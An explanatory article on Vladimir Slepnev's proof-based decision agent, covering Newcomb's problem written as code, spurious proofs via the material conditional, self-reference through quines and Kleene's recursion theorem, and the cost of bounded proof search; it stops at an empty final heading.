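# A decision agent that reads its own source code and acts on what it can prove

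## A program that must choose inside a larger program

A proof-based decision agent is a computer program that searches for mathematical proofs of statements of the form "if this program outputs a, the result is worth u", and then outputs the action with the best proven result. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent with given preferences should choose, and uses tools from mathematical logic. Such a program would run on an ordinary computer, but far too slowly to be practical. It is of theoretical interest because it gives one precise answer to the old question of what it can mean for a deterministic machine to weigh an option that it will not take.

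Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who posts as cousin_it on the discussion forum LessWrong, published the construction in August 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, an expanded version of an email to a decision theory mailing list. He claimed priority only for the formalization and credited the underlying ideas to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. Yudkowsky had proposed that a theory of choice should represent the decision-maker as a computation, an idea he worked out at length in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010). Dai built on this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), where the decision-maker is an algorithm that has its own source code and an input string, and must choose an output string. His proposal, updateless decision theory (UDT), left the hard part, working out what follows from each output, to an unspecified "mathematical intuition module". Nesov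 contributed the notion of "ambient control", on which an agent influences its surroundings wherever something depends logically on its decision, not only where it acts. He set this out a few weeks after Slepnev's post, in *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010).

### The two programs

The setting contains two programs and nothing else. The program agent() makes the decision: it takes no input and returns a whole number that stands for an action. The program utility() plays the part of the world. It calls agent(), perhaps several times, and returns a number that measures how good the result is. (Slepnev's post calls this program world(), but his original email had utility(), which is the clearer name for something whose only output is a score.)

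Both programs are deterministic, so each returns the same value every time it runs. agent() has access to the source code of both, and can obtain its own by Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory. The programmer's task is to write agent() so that utility() returns as high a number as possible, for many different utility() programs, without knowing in advance which one will be used.

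Most formal theories of choice start with an agent that stands outside its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" and gives the example of AIXI, an idealized learning agent that no computer could run, although a computer could run every environment it deals with. In Slepnev's setting, the agent and its world are both programs, and the agent is a subroutine of the world.

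### Newcomb's problem as code

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb. According to *Newcomb's problem*, a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, the philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss it in print. A player faces two boxes. One holds 1,000 dollars, and the other, which is closed, holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before the choice, a prediction algorithm deduces what the player will do and puts the million in the closed box only if the player will take that box alone.

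Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* that the paradox arises because game theory appears to give two conflicting recommendations. Taking both boxes looks right because their contents are already fixed, and together they always hold 1,000 dollars more than the closed box alone. Taking only the closed box also looks right, because players who do so get a million dollars.

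Slepnev's version, with his world() renamed, is three lines long. Action 1 takes the closed box alone and action 2 takes both.

```
def utility():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The first call to agent() is the prediction, and the second, in the last line, is the real choice. If agent() returns 1, the closed box is filled, the last line adds nothing, and utility() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the closed box stays empty, the last line adds the other box, and utility() returns 1,000. It cannot return 1,001,000, the result that people who recommend taking both boxes have in mind, because the first call would have to return 1 and the second 2, and two runs of the same deterministic program return the same value.

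An outside observer can easily tell a good agent from a bad one by trying each as agent() and comparing what utility() returns. With a program that always returns 1, utility() returns 1,000,000, and with one that always returns 2, it returns 1,000. Slepnev suggested this method when a reader asked how to compare agents.

agent() can't choose by simply running utility() and looking at the result, because utility() calls agent(), which would run utility() again, and the computation would never end. A reader of the post suggested replacing the calls to agent() with a constant, first 1 and then 2, running the altered program each time, and returning whichever constant gave the better result. This works for the three lines above.

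Replacing calls to agent() with constants stops working when the world also depends on the agent's choice through a different program. In a variant by Nesov, the predictor runs agent2() instead of agent(). The two programs return the same value but may be written differently. The box-filling line now tests agent2(), and only the last line still calls agent(). If constants replace that call, 2 yields 1,000 more than 1 whatever the predictor has done. So the agent returns 2, and agent2() does too, which leaves the closed box empty and the agent with 1,000.

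Nesov explains that utility() has no parameter. It does contain calls to agent(), but pasting the code of agent() in place of each call would leave no single element to call a control variable. The code of utility() fixes its output, just as the terms of a long sum fix its value. The agent() program has to work out from the code how that output depends on its decision.

### The option that cannot happen

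Suppose that agent() in fact returns 1. This follows from its code, so the statement "agent() = 2" is false in the same way that "7 × 8 = 54" is false, and no change in outside circumstances could have made it true. Asking what utility() would have returned if agent() had returned 2 therefore means asking about a logically impossible situation. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein use the philosophical term "counterpossible" for such a supposition and grant that the question looks ill-defined at a glance. Yet a program that must choose between 1 and 2 seems to need an answer to it.

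Everyday suppositions don't cause this trouble. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave the example of supposing that there were an apple in the air here. To find out what would happen, we can take the present state of the world, add the apple, and apply the laws of physics, which make it fall. We can try to treat decisions the same way, by taking the state of the world at the moment of choice, changing only the chooser, and seeing what follows. Causal decision theory, the standard theory among academics, prescribes roughly this. In Newcomb's problem, this change leaves the prediction as it was. If the closed box is full with probability p, taking it alone yields 1,000,000p dollars on average and taking both yields 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the theory recommends taking both boxes for every value of p.

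Evidential decision theory, the main rival, instead judges an action by how good the world is likely to be given that one takes it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out a different problem with this approach. An accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to any action that the agent does not take, and probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined.

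Many decision theorists would not count the first result as a failure. They hold that it is rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Their reasoning is the same as for the two boxes. That dispute is about what a player should do once the boxes are full, whereas Slepnev asks which program to write. There is little room for argument about that, since a program that returns 2 ends up with 1,000 and a program that returns 1 ends up with 1,000,000.

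A solution must give a definite meaning to "if agent() returned 2, utility() would return u" even though agent() does not return 2. It must assign a single u to each action, in this case 1,000 and not zero or five million. It must find these numbers in the source code without anyone marking the places where the decision matters, or it will go wrong on disguised copies. The number it assigns to the action actually taken must be the true one. Soares and Fallenstein want a more general procedure that would identify the best available decision given any description of a problem, even if no computer could run it. In 2014 they wrote that the theory of counterfactual reasoning this requires did not yet exist. Slepnev offers a program that one could write down. It treats the "if" as the "implies" of formal logic and accepts a statement about consequences only when it has a proof.

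### Proofs and Peano arithmetic

A formal proof is a list of statements in an exact symbolic language. Each statement must either be an axiom, which is an assumption fixed at the start, or follow from earlier statements by one of a few fixed rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A computer can also find proofs by a crude method: generating every possible string of symbols up to some length and keeping those that pass the check.

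Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal theory of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol for zero and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Its axioms lay down that zero comes after no number and that different numbers have different successors, how to add and multiply, and that whatever holds of zero and passes from each number to the next holds of all numbers (the principle of induction). The two axioms for addition are x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y). Here is a complete proof that 1 + 1 = 2:

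1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), by the second axiom, with S0 for x and 0 for y.
2. S0 + 0 = S0, by the first axiom, with S0 for x.
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by putting line 2 into line 1.

A theory of numbers can also deal with programs, because a single number can encode all the successive states of a program's finite run. "agent() = 1" then abbreviates the arithmetical statement that some number encodes a complete run of agent() ending with the output 1. When a program stops with a given output, PA proves that it does, because the run, written out step by step, supplies the proof.

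A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound theory must be consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory need not be sound. Suppose agent() returns 1. A theory whose only axiom is "agent() = 2" is consistent, because nothing in it contradicts the axiom, but unsound, because the axiom is false. The distinction is easy to miss. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev (2011) first wrote "inconsistent" at a step of a proof where only "unsound" followed, and changed the word after a reader noticed. Mathematicians generally take PA to be sound.

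### "Implies"

In formal logic "P implies Q" makes a very weak claim. It is false if P is true and Q is false, and it is true in every other case. Logicians call this the material conditional, and it requires no connection between P and Q. "If 3 is even, then the moon is made of cheese" counts as true, because 3 is not even. Applied to Newcomb's problem, with an agent() that returns 1, the rule gives the following:

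| Statement | Premise | Conclusion | Whole statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000,000 | true | true | true |
| agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000 | true | false | false |
| agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000 | false | false | true |
| agent() = 2 implies utility() = 5,000,000 | false | false | true |

The statement in the last row is true only because the agent does not take both boxes, since taking both never yields five million. Slepnev remarks that, by this standard, it is also true that a different choice would have made Santa appear. So the agent could not choose sensibly by the truth of such statements alone. But statements with the same truth value can have very different proofs, as the third and fourth rows show.

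The proof of the third row assumes that agent() = 2 and follows the code of utility(). The second line sets the closed box to 0 and the last line adds 1,000, so utility() = 1,000. Deriving this conclusion from the assumption proves the implication. The proof does not assert that agent() returns 2 or depend on how agent() works inside. The same method, starting from agent() = 1, proves the first row.

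The fourth row has a proof too, for an agent that returns 1, but it takes another route:

1. agent() does not return 2. (PA proves this, from the run of agent() that ends in 1.)
2. Assume that agent() = 2.
3. Then at least one of these holds: agent() = 2, or utility() = 5,000,000. (A statement that is true stays true when one adds "or" and anything else.)
4. Line 1 rules out the first of the two, so utility() = 5,000,000.
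5. Hence agent() = 2 implies utility() = 5,000,000.

Lines 1 and 2 contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction, which logicians call the principle of explosion. The same argument would work with any number in place of five million, whatever utility() does with the action. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) states the general rule that if PA proves that the agent does not take an action, then for every u it also proves that taking the action implies a utility of u. Such a proof of the utility is called spurious, while a genuine proof follows the action through the code of utility(). The proof checker accepts both. An agent that found the five-line proof above while still deciding, and believed it, would take both boxes, expecting five million dollars.

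## How a program gets hold of its own source code

agent() takes no input. If it is to search for proofs about its own code, the whole of that code must already lie somewhere inside it, and it is not obvious that this is possible.

### Why a plain quotation fails

A finite program cannot contain its own complete text between quotation marks. The quoted text would have to be as long as the program, but the program also contains the quotation marks and at least one instruction that uses the quotation, so it must be longer than the text it quotes. Updating the quotation to match the program doesn't help, because each update changes the program again.

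agent() can't get its source code by calling itself, because a call returns an action, such as 1. In this case it wouldn't return even that, because the calls would never end, just as when agent() runs utility().

On an ordinary computer, a program can easily get its own source code by reading the file that contains it. *Löb's Theorem*, an anonymous 2016 preprint on self-reference in programs and proofs, includes a one-line Python program that opens its own file and prints the contents. The preprint presents this as a "cheeky" solution, since the Python interpreter finds the text. Reading the file is a more serious problem for a proof-based agent, because the program's behavior then depends on the contents of a disk, and a formal proof about the program would have to describe the disk as well.

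The argument about length rules out only a program that contains a complete, literal quotation of itself. A program can still contain something shorter from which it can compute its full text.

### A template and its quotation

Here is an instruction in English:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the same line. The quoted text repeats only the part of the line outside the quotation marks, so it can be shorter than the line. The writer copies it twice, once without quotation marks and once with them, and the two copies make up the whole line.

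Programmers call a program that prints exactly its own text a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. This one, in Python, is a small variation on a quine in *Löb's Theorem*:

```
T = 'T = %r\nprint(T %% T)'
print(T % T)
```

T is a template, that is, a piece of text with a hole in it. The symbol %r marks the hole, \n stands for a line break, and %% stands for a single per cent sign, because Python would otherwise take the sign for the start of another hole. The expression T % T fills the hole in T with T itself, in quoted form. The result has three parts:

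1. Before the hole, the template contains "T = ", and this comes out unchanged.
2. In the hole, Python puts the template, with its quotation marks and with \n and %% as the programmer typed them. This completes the first line of the program.
3. After the hole come a line break and print(T %% T), where the double sign turns into a single one. This is the second line of the program.

Some quines work by running a program on its own quotation rather than by filling a hole. *Algebra of Self-Expression* (Moss, 2023) gives a short, well-known example in Lisp, and Moss remarks that the Python quines he has seen online rely on substitution instead. He classifies all the quines allowed by two small systems of equations for programs, and takes this to explain why quines in any language are "pretty much the same, except for inessential details". The classification covers only quines built by self-application,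 not substitution, so his claim is plausible but unproved for the Python program above.

### From the quine to agent()

A quine prints its text, whereas an agent has to do something else with it. The change is small. Instead of printing T % T, the next program stores it under the name "source":

```
T = 'T = %r\nsource = T %% T\nprint(len(source))'
source = T % T
print(len(source))
```

After the second line runs, `source` holds the complete text of the program. The third line counts the characters in that text, including the two line breaks, and prints 83. The third line could instead compress the text, translate it, or look for proofs about it.

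Whenever the programmer changes the lines below T, the template needs the same change. This takes no thought: copy the lines into T, write \n for each line break, and double each per cent sign. A short script can do it. With that settled, the program can grow into a skeleton of the agent and its world:

```
T = '...'

def utility():
    ...

def search(source):
    ...

def agent():
    source = T % T
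    return search(source)
```

The dots after `T` stand for a quotation of everything else in the file. The dots under `utility()` stand for the three lines of Newcomb's problem, or for any other world. `agent()` rebuilds the text of the file and passes it to `search()`, which goes through all proofs up to length `N`, the proof bound. `search()` picks out the proofs about the programs in `source` and returns an action by a fixed choice rule.

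The text must include search() as well as agent(). The output of agent() depends on the search, so a proof about agent() may have to follow the code of search().

The skeleton also gives the agent the text of utility(), which contains calls to the agent, because both programs are in one file and T quotes that file. If the programmer replaces utility(), its lines and the string T change, but the lines of agent() and search() stay the same. In this sense the programmer can write the agent without knowing which world it will face.

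*AI cooperation in practice*, a note on programs that prove things about themselves that Slepnev published under his forum name, Cousin it, gives a skeleton of a main() program that "knows its own source code (by quining)". A comment marks where the quining code would go. The program searches for proofs of strings such as "main()==1". These strings can be short because the quine gives the search the definitions of main() and every other function. The language of Peano arithmetic has no names for programs, so a statement about a program in that language must contain the number that encodes the program's text.

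### Kleene's second recursion theorem

None of this depends on Python. The logician Stephen Cole Kleene published the general result in 1938. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) reports that the statement and its complete proof took up the last two lines of a section in a short note. When students later asked Kleene how he had found it, he said, perhaps as a joke, that he had just fiddled around with one of the assumptions.

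Write {p}(y) for the output of program p on input y. A number can encode a program's text, so programs can take other programs as inputs. The theorem is as follows:

**For every computable function Q(e, y) there is a program e such that {e}(y) = Q(e, y) for every input y.**

Q is any computation that takes a program text e and an ordinary input y. By the theorem, some program computes Q with its own text as e. A programmer can write this program as if its text were one of the inputs, although nobody supplies it.

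The proof makes two assumptions about the programming language. One is that every computable function has a program. The other is the s-m-n theorem, which concerns fixing an input in advance. It provides a computable function S which takes a program p with two inputs and a value a, and returns the text of a program with one input, such that

{S(p, a)}(y) = {p}(a, y).

If p adds its two inputs, S(p, 5) is a program that adds 5 to its only input. To produce it, S just writes the value 5 into the text of p. The proof of the recursion theorem then runs:

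1. The function Q(S(t, t), y), with inputs t and y, is computable, because Q and S are. So some program d computes it: {d}(t, y) = Q(S(t, t), y).
2. Let e be S(d, d), the program d with its own text written in as its first input.
3. Then {e}(y) = {S(d, d)}(y) = {d}(d, y) = Q(S(d, d), y) = Q(e, y).

In line 3, the first and last equalities hold by the choice of e, the second by the s-m-n theorem, and the third by line 1 with d in place of t.

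This construction works like the quine. The program d is the template, and writing d into d corresponds to filling the hole in T with T. When e runs, it holds only the text of d. It computes S(d, d), which is the text of e, and passes it to Q. If Q returns the program text it receives, e is a quine. Moschovakis uses nearly the same method to obtain a Turing machine (the standard abstract model of a computer) that starts on a blank tape and prints a description of itself.

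Moss gives a second proof alongside Kleene's. It uses a program q which, on input x, outputs the text of a program that computes Q({x}(x), y) for each y. Let e be {q}(q), the text that q outputs when given its own text. By the choice of q, running e on y gives Q({q}(q), y), which is Q(e, y). Here q takes the place of S in Kleene's proof, and both proofs apply a program to its own text.

Moschovakis repeats the logician Leo Harrington's summary of the theorem, "You need a number z̃? You got it!", and describes eighteen results that use it, from most parts of logic.

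### The proof search as Q

To get the agent, take Q to be the proof search. For the basic construction there is no input y, and Q(e) is the following procedure:

1. Take the program text e and write it into the world, wherever utility() needs the definition of agent(). The result is the complete text of utility().
2. Search the strings of symbols up to length N for proofs of statements of the form "program e returns a implies utility() returns u".
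3. Return an action according to the choice rule, or a default action if there is nothing to choose from.

Q is computable because each step is mechanical and the list of strings is finite. Its definition is not circular, because Q treats e as the text of an arbitrary program. By the recursion theorem, there is a program e with {e}() = Q(e). This program is agent(), and it searches for proofs about itself.

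Let y be the text of a world, and let Q(e, y) be the search for proofs about program e in world y. The version of the theorem with an input y then gives a single agent that can take any world's text as input. A world that calls this agent must pass it the world's own text, so utility() must also be self-referential. This requires applying the theorem a second time, with the world in the role of e.

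Soares and Fallenstein use a similar setup. Their decision algorithm, UDT(E, A), takes descriptions of an environment and an agent, and the agent need not be the algorithm itself. They are interested in the case A() = UDT(E, A), where the two are the same, and they cite Kleene's theorem to show that such an A exists. This matters because they also show that the algorithm can misjudge the options of a different agent. Their proof search is unbounded, so it needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines at once whether a given computation ever stops. Kleene's proof also works for programs with such a device, because S still only has to write a value into a text.

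Other writers take access to the source for granted. *What a reduction of "could" could look like* stipulates that agent() has the code of both programs. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* makes the same stipulation and adds that a complete definition of the universe must include the agent's definition. Benson-Tilsen gives his agent "a complete description of the universe, including itself" and does not explain how it gets one. The recursion theorem supplies the missing explanation, so the omission leaves no gap in their arguments.

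Having the source code does not guarantee that useful proofs about it exist. Benson-Tilsen assumes this separately and calls the assumption transparency. It holds if, whenever the agent takes an action and the universe returns u, PA proves that the action implies u. The three-line program for Newcomb's problem easily meets this condition. A universe whose output depends on an unsolved mathematical question might not, even if the agent had all of its code.

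### Having the code and running it

A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post thought that the agent would never finish, for example when utility() computes the payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical copies of agent(). The commenter had assumed that the agent would find its proofs by simulating utility(), which would go on forever. Slepnev replied that agent() lists proofs up to a maximum length and "doesn't call itself recursively".

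The search treats the text of agent() as a string of symbols. The string contains function calls, but reading them does not run them. When utility() calls agent(), one search runs. It goes through a finite list of proofs and stops, however often the name agent() appears in them.

Kleene's theorem alone does not guarantee that agent() stops. The theorem provides a program e that behaves as Q does on e's own text, so if Q runs forever on that text, e does too. For example, if Q(e, y) is the instruction "run program e on y and add 1 to the result", the theorem gives a program e with {e}(y) = {e}(y) + 1. No number satisfies this equation, so e never returns a value and calls itself forever. In contrast, agent() stops because its bounded proof search doesn't run e. The search therefore stops for every text e, including the text of a program that never stops.

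Slepnev's skeleton includes both uses of code. The function eval() runs a piece of code, while proves() looks for a proof that the code evaluates to true, working from definitions "known by quining". main() calls proves() but not eval(). The skeleton includes eval() because the statements in Slepnev's mathematical argument about main() refer to it.

### The diagonal lemma

Arithmetic has no programs to run, only formulas, but the same device works there. Every formula has a code number, its Gödel number, named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Write ⌜ψ⌝ for the Gödel number of a sentence ψ. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart of the recursion theorem:

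**For every formula φ(x) there is a sentence ψ such that PA proves: ψ if and only if φ(⌜ψ⌝).**

So whatever property φ expresses, some sentence is provably equivalent to the claim that its own number has that property. The proof follows Kleene's almost line for line:

1. Let sub(n, m) be the Gödel number of the sentence that results from writing the number m in place of x in the formula with Gödel number n. This function is computable, and PA can prove each of its values.
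2. Let δ(x) be the formula φ(sub(x, x)), and let d be its Gödel number.
3. Let ψ be δ(d), which is the sentence φ(sub(d, d)).
4. By the definition of sub, sub(d, d) is the Gödel number of δ(d), and that is ⌜ψ⌝. PA proves this equation, so it also proves that ψ holds if and only if φ(⌜ψ⌝) does.

The function sub plays the role of S. If φ(x) expresses "PA does not prove the sentence with number x", then ψ is Gödel's sentence, which is true if and only if PA does not prove it. Slepnev uses a version of the lemma for code, which provides a string called "box" that evaluates to the same value as a statement about proofs of box. His argument about what main() returns starts from this equivalence.

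*Löb's Theorem* uses the template trick to construct the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then Santa Claus exists", and then tries the same with "true" in place of "provable". In the preprint's setting, using the truth of a quoted sentence means evaluating it, so the "true" version makes the program evaluate the same sentence again and loop forever. The "provable" version does not loop because it only mentions the sentence, and self-reference is safe for a proof-based agent for the same reason.

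### Agents that are formulas

With the diagonal lemma, a decision agent can be a formula of arithmetic and not a program at all. Take a world U that returns a pair of payoffs, one for each of two players, and an agent A(u, i) that returns C or D. The input u is the Gödel number of the world's formula, and i indicates which player the agent is. Three rules, which follow the pattern of the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, fix what A returns:

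1. If PA proves that A takes one of the two actions, A takes the other.
2. Otherwise, if there are numbers a and b, with a greater than b, such that PA proves that C yields a and D yields b, A takes C.
3. Otherwise A takes D.

This definition is circular, since the rules refer to what PA proves about A. We can remove the circularity by first writing an ordinary formula F(x, u, i) whose rules refer to "the formula with Gödel number x" wherever they now mention A. A version of the diagonal lemma that allows extra variables then gives a formula A for which PA proves that A(u, i) and F(⌜A⌝, u, i) are equivalent. F corresponds to Q, and A to the program e.

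An assumption only slightly stronger than the consistency of PA is enough to prove two facts about these agents. In a simple problem where C yields a and D yields b, the agent takes C exactly when a is greater than b. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against itself, it cooperates. In that game, the world U has to pass its own Gödel number to both players, so its definition also needs the diagonal lemma.

The rules treat C and D differently, since only C can be chosen because of a proof that it is better. The result for the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore doesn't automatically carry over when the two actions swap roles, making mutual D the better outcome for both players. A separate proof shows that it still holds, with both agents playing D.

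Formula agents are convenient in proofs because they need no bound N, but A is in general not computable. Applying the third rule requires knowing that PA has no proof of a certain kind, however long, and no finite search can establish that in every case. The formula defines which action the agent takes without giving a method for finding it, whereas agent(), with its bounded search, is a program that a computer could run.

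## How the agent searches for proofs about its actions

Unlike a formula agent, agent() has to search through proofs one at a time. Peano arithmetic has no names for programs, so "agent() = 1" first has to be translated into a statement about numbers.

### A run as a number

Take a program much smaller than agent():

```
def count():
    n = 0
    while n < 2:
        n = n + 1
    return n
```

While this runs, n takes the values 0, 1 and 2. A single number can record the list. Add one to each value, use the results as powers of the first three primes, and multiply: 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250. Factorizing 2,250 gives the list back. (Without the added one, a value of 0 would leave no trace.) "count() = 2" is then short for "there is a number c that encodes a list with these properties":

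- The list starts with 0.
- Every entry except the last is below 2, and the entry after it is one larger.
- The last entry is not below 2, and it equals 2.

The number 2,250 meets all three conditions, so the sentence is true.

For a larger program, each entry has to record the whole state of the computation: the line about to run, the value of every variable, and any calls that have not yet returned. The conditions keep the same shape. The list begins with the program's starting state, each later state follows from the one before by the rules of the programming language, and the last state is a finished one with the stated output. Let Run(e, c, a) be the formula for "c encodes a finished run of the program with number e, and the run ends with output a". Gödel showed how to encode lists using addition and multiplication alone, so the formula needs no symbol for powers. If e is the number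 of agent()'s source text, then:

**"agent() = a" means: there is a number c such that Run(e, c, a).**

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent definition for programs that read each other's code before playing a game. Each program runs for a limited number of steps, called fuel, and plays an action if it returns that action with some amount of fuel. No program can play two different actions, because programs are deterministic and extra fuel never changes an answer already returned.

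*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) relies on a general fact behind such translations. For every computable function f there is a formula Γ(x, y) such that, for each number x, PA proves that Γ(x, y) holds exactly when y = f(x). Many formulas satisfy this condition, and the choice among them matters. If agent() returns 1, the formula "y = 1" satisfies it, but using that formula would make "agent() = 2" short for "2 = 1". PA refutes "2 = 1" in a few lines, so it would have a very short spurious proof that action 2 leads to any outcome whatever. With the formula built from runs, refuting "agent() = 2" requires a proof about what the program does.

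The numbers in these sentences are large. At seven binary digits per character, the 83-character program that counts its own characters becomes a number with 581 binary digits. Writing that number in the basic notation of Peano arithmetic, where 5 is SSSSS0, would take more than 10^174 symbols. Critch therefore allows binary numerals, where 5 is 101. He also allows a line of a proof to introduce an abbreviation, so a long number has to appear in full only once. These conventions don't change which statements have proofs, but they greatly shorten the proofs, which matters because the agent only searches for proofs up to a limited length.

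### The consequence statement

Let w be the number of the complete text of utility(), including the definition of agent() that it calls. "utility() = u" means that there is a number d such that Run(w, d, u). A consequence statement joins the two sentences:

**(there is a c such that Run(e, c, a)) implies (there is a d such that Run(w, d, u)).**

Each pair of an action a and a utility u gives a different statement, which can be built by joining strings. In the skeleton by Cousin it, outputs(x) appends x to the string "main()==", and implies() computes the material conditional, returning its second argument if the first is true and returning true otherwise.

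### Listing, checking and filtering

The function search(), which the skeleton of the agent left empty, can now have a body:

```
def search(source):
    theorems = []
    for text in strings(N):
        if is_proof(text):
            pair = read_consequence(last_line(text), source)
            if pair is not None:
                theorems.append(pair)
    return choose(theorems)
```

The enumerator, strings(N), produces every string of up to N symbols, nearly all of them gibberish. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives the code for an enumerator that works like a car's mileage counter. The last symbol runs through the whole alphabet, then the symbol before it moves on by one, and when every position has reached the end of the alphabet, the string grows by one symbol.

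N has to limit the number of symbols in a proof, not the number of lines. Critch points out that a three-line proof is not short if its first line would not fit on any computer. The agent's search through all three-line proofs also might never end, because a line can be any length and so there are infinitely many three-line strings.

The checker, is_proof(), goes through a string line by line. In the version of Peano arithmetic (PA) that Critch describes, the only rule for deriving a line from earlier ones is modus ponens, which allows Q once the proof contains both P and "P implies Q". Lines that introduce or expand an abbreviation are also allowed. The principle of induction gives PA infinitely many axioms, one for each formula, but these all share a pattern that a program can recognize. If each use of modus ponens includes the numbers of the lines it draws on, the checker only has to compare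 strings, and Critch expects the checking time to grow roughly in proportion to the length of the proof.

The filter, read_consequence(), computes e and w from the source text and checks whether the last line of the proof matches the pattern of a consequence statement. If it does, the filter returns the pair (a, u). Otherwise it returns nothing. Checking the last line is enough because if a consequence statement occurs in the middle of a proof, the part ending at that line is itself a proof, and the enumerator produces it separately.

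Critch and colleagues give their programs a simpler task. Their proof_search() takes one fixed statement, such as "the opponent will defect", and returns "true" as soon as it finds a proof. Slepnev's agent isn't given the possible utilities, so it can't fix a statement in advance and instead collects every consequence statement it proves.

An example in the same paper shows the effect of N. A program searches for a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates if it finds none. The opponent ignores its input and always defects. With a limit of 10 characters, the search fails because no proof is that short, and the program cooperates. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects. If N were too small, Slepnev's agent would end up with an empty list. When a reader of the 2010 post asked about this, Slepnev suggested that the agent could then return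 a random action, or zero.

### The two theorems for Newcomb's problem

With a large enough N, the list for Newcomb's problem includes two theorems with genuine proofs. One of them is that agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000. The proof follows the code of utility() from the assumption, as before. In arithmetic, this means taking an unspecified run of agent() and building a run of utility() around it:

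1. Assume that agent() = 2. Then some number c encodes a finished run of agent() with output 2.
2. Start a run of utility(). Its first line sets box1 to 1,000.
3. The next line calls agent(). Copy the states encoded in c into the run at this point. The call returns 2.
4. The test agent() == 2 succeeds, so box2 becomes 0.
5. The last line calls agent() again. Copy in the same states again. The call returns 2, the test succeeds, and the expression in parentheses takes the value of box1, which is 1,000.
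6. utility() returns 0 + 1,000 = 1,000. The states listed in steps 2 to 5, with this return at the end, form a finished run of utility(). Some number d encodes it, so utility() = 1,000.
7. Hence agent() = 2 implies utility() = 1,000.

The proof for the other action differs in the tests:

1. Assume that agent() = 1, and let c encode a finished run with output 1.
2. The first line of utility() sets box1 to 1,000.
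3. The call in the next line returns 1. The test asks whether 1 = 2, and PA proves that it does not: if S0 = SS0, then 0 = S0, because different numbers have different successors, but zero comes after no number. So box2 becomes 1,000,000.
4. The call in the last line also returns 1, so the test fails again and the expression in parentheses is 0.
5. utility() returns 1,000,000 + 0 = 1,000,000, and some number d encodes the run.
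6. Hence agent() = 1 implies utility() = 1,000,000.

A proof that the checker accepts would follow these steps, but it would be much longer because each step expands into many small ones.

Both proofs use the text of utility() but not that of agent(). They copy c whole, without analyzing the steps between its first and last states. The number e occurs in the theorem because the theorem is about this particular program, but no step of the proof analyzes e. The same steps would prove the corresponding theorems if we replaced agent() with any other program that takes no input. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev called the two theorems easy and "derivable even without looking at the source code of agent()". He added in the discussion that most proofs of this kind, perhaps all, only have to find the places where the world calls the agent.

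That remark holds for worlds that call the agent by name. In Nesov's variant with agent2(), the proof must also show that the two programs return the same value, which requires examining the source code of both.

### Why the search ends

The search goes through a finite list of strings and never runs agent(), so it stops no matter what utility() does with the result. In Newcomb's problem, utility() calls agent() twice, so one run of utility() contains two complete searches. Both give the same answer, so the second only doubles the computation.

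A simulation of utility() would never end, because it would have to produce the run c. The proofs above assume only that c is a finished run and don't require computing it.

A complete record of the run of agent() is a proof of what agent() outputs, but that proof is far longer than N because it needs at least one step for every string the search examines.

A program's output may also have shorter proofs, but not always one within the limit of the program's own search. Duclaux and colleagues give an example in which a program searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it will play D. It plays C if it finds one and D otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would play C, but it would also have to play D because the proof system is sound. So no such proof exists, and the program plays D. The statement "this program plays D" is therefore true but has no proof of k symbols or fewer, although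 it can be proved at greater length by writing out the failed search.

### What it costs

Suppose the proof language has 30 symbols. The number of strings with up to N symbols is 30 + 30² + ... + 30^N, which is slightly more than 30^N. For N = 100 this is about 5 × 10^147. A computer that checked a billion billion strings every second would need about 10^112 times the present age of the universe to check them all. The enumerator that Critch and colleagues publish uses a larger alphabet, the 100 characters that Python counts as printable, which gives about 10^200 strings for the same N.

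Proofs of up to 100 symbols don't get the agent very far, either. Without its comments, the three-line proof that 1 + 1 = 2 has 31 symbols, counting two line breaks. There are about 6 × 10^45 strings of up to 31 symbols, and the same computer would take about 2 × 10^20 years to go through them. Newcomb's problem needs a far larger N. The text of utility(), with its opening line, is 120 characters long, so the number w alone has at least 840 binary digits, before we count the text of agent(). N = 100 is therefore too small to hold even the theorem. With N = 1,000, there are about 10^1477 strings.

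Slepnev's post described the algorithm as "implementable today in any ordinary programming language", and a competent programmer could write it. A commenter replied that enumerating all proofs was surely too slow even for the toy version of Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev agreed: "Of course it's all completely impractical." He suggested that an algorithm that accepts proofs from outside, for example by reading books on game theory, might be closer to reality.

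### Attempts at a faster search

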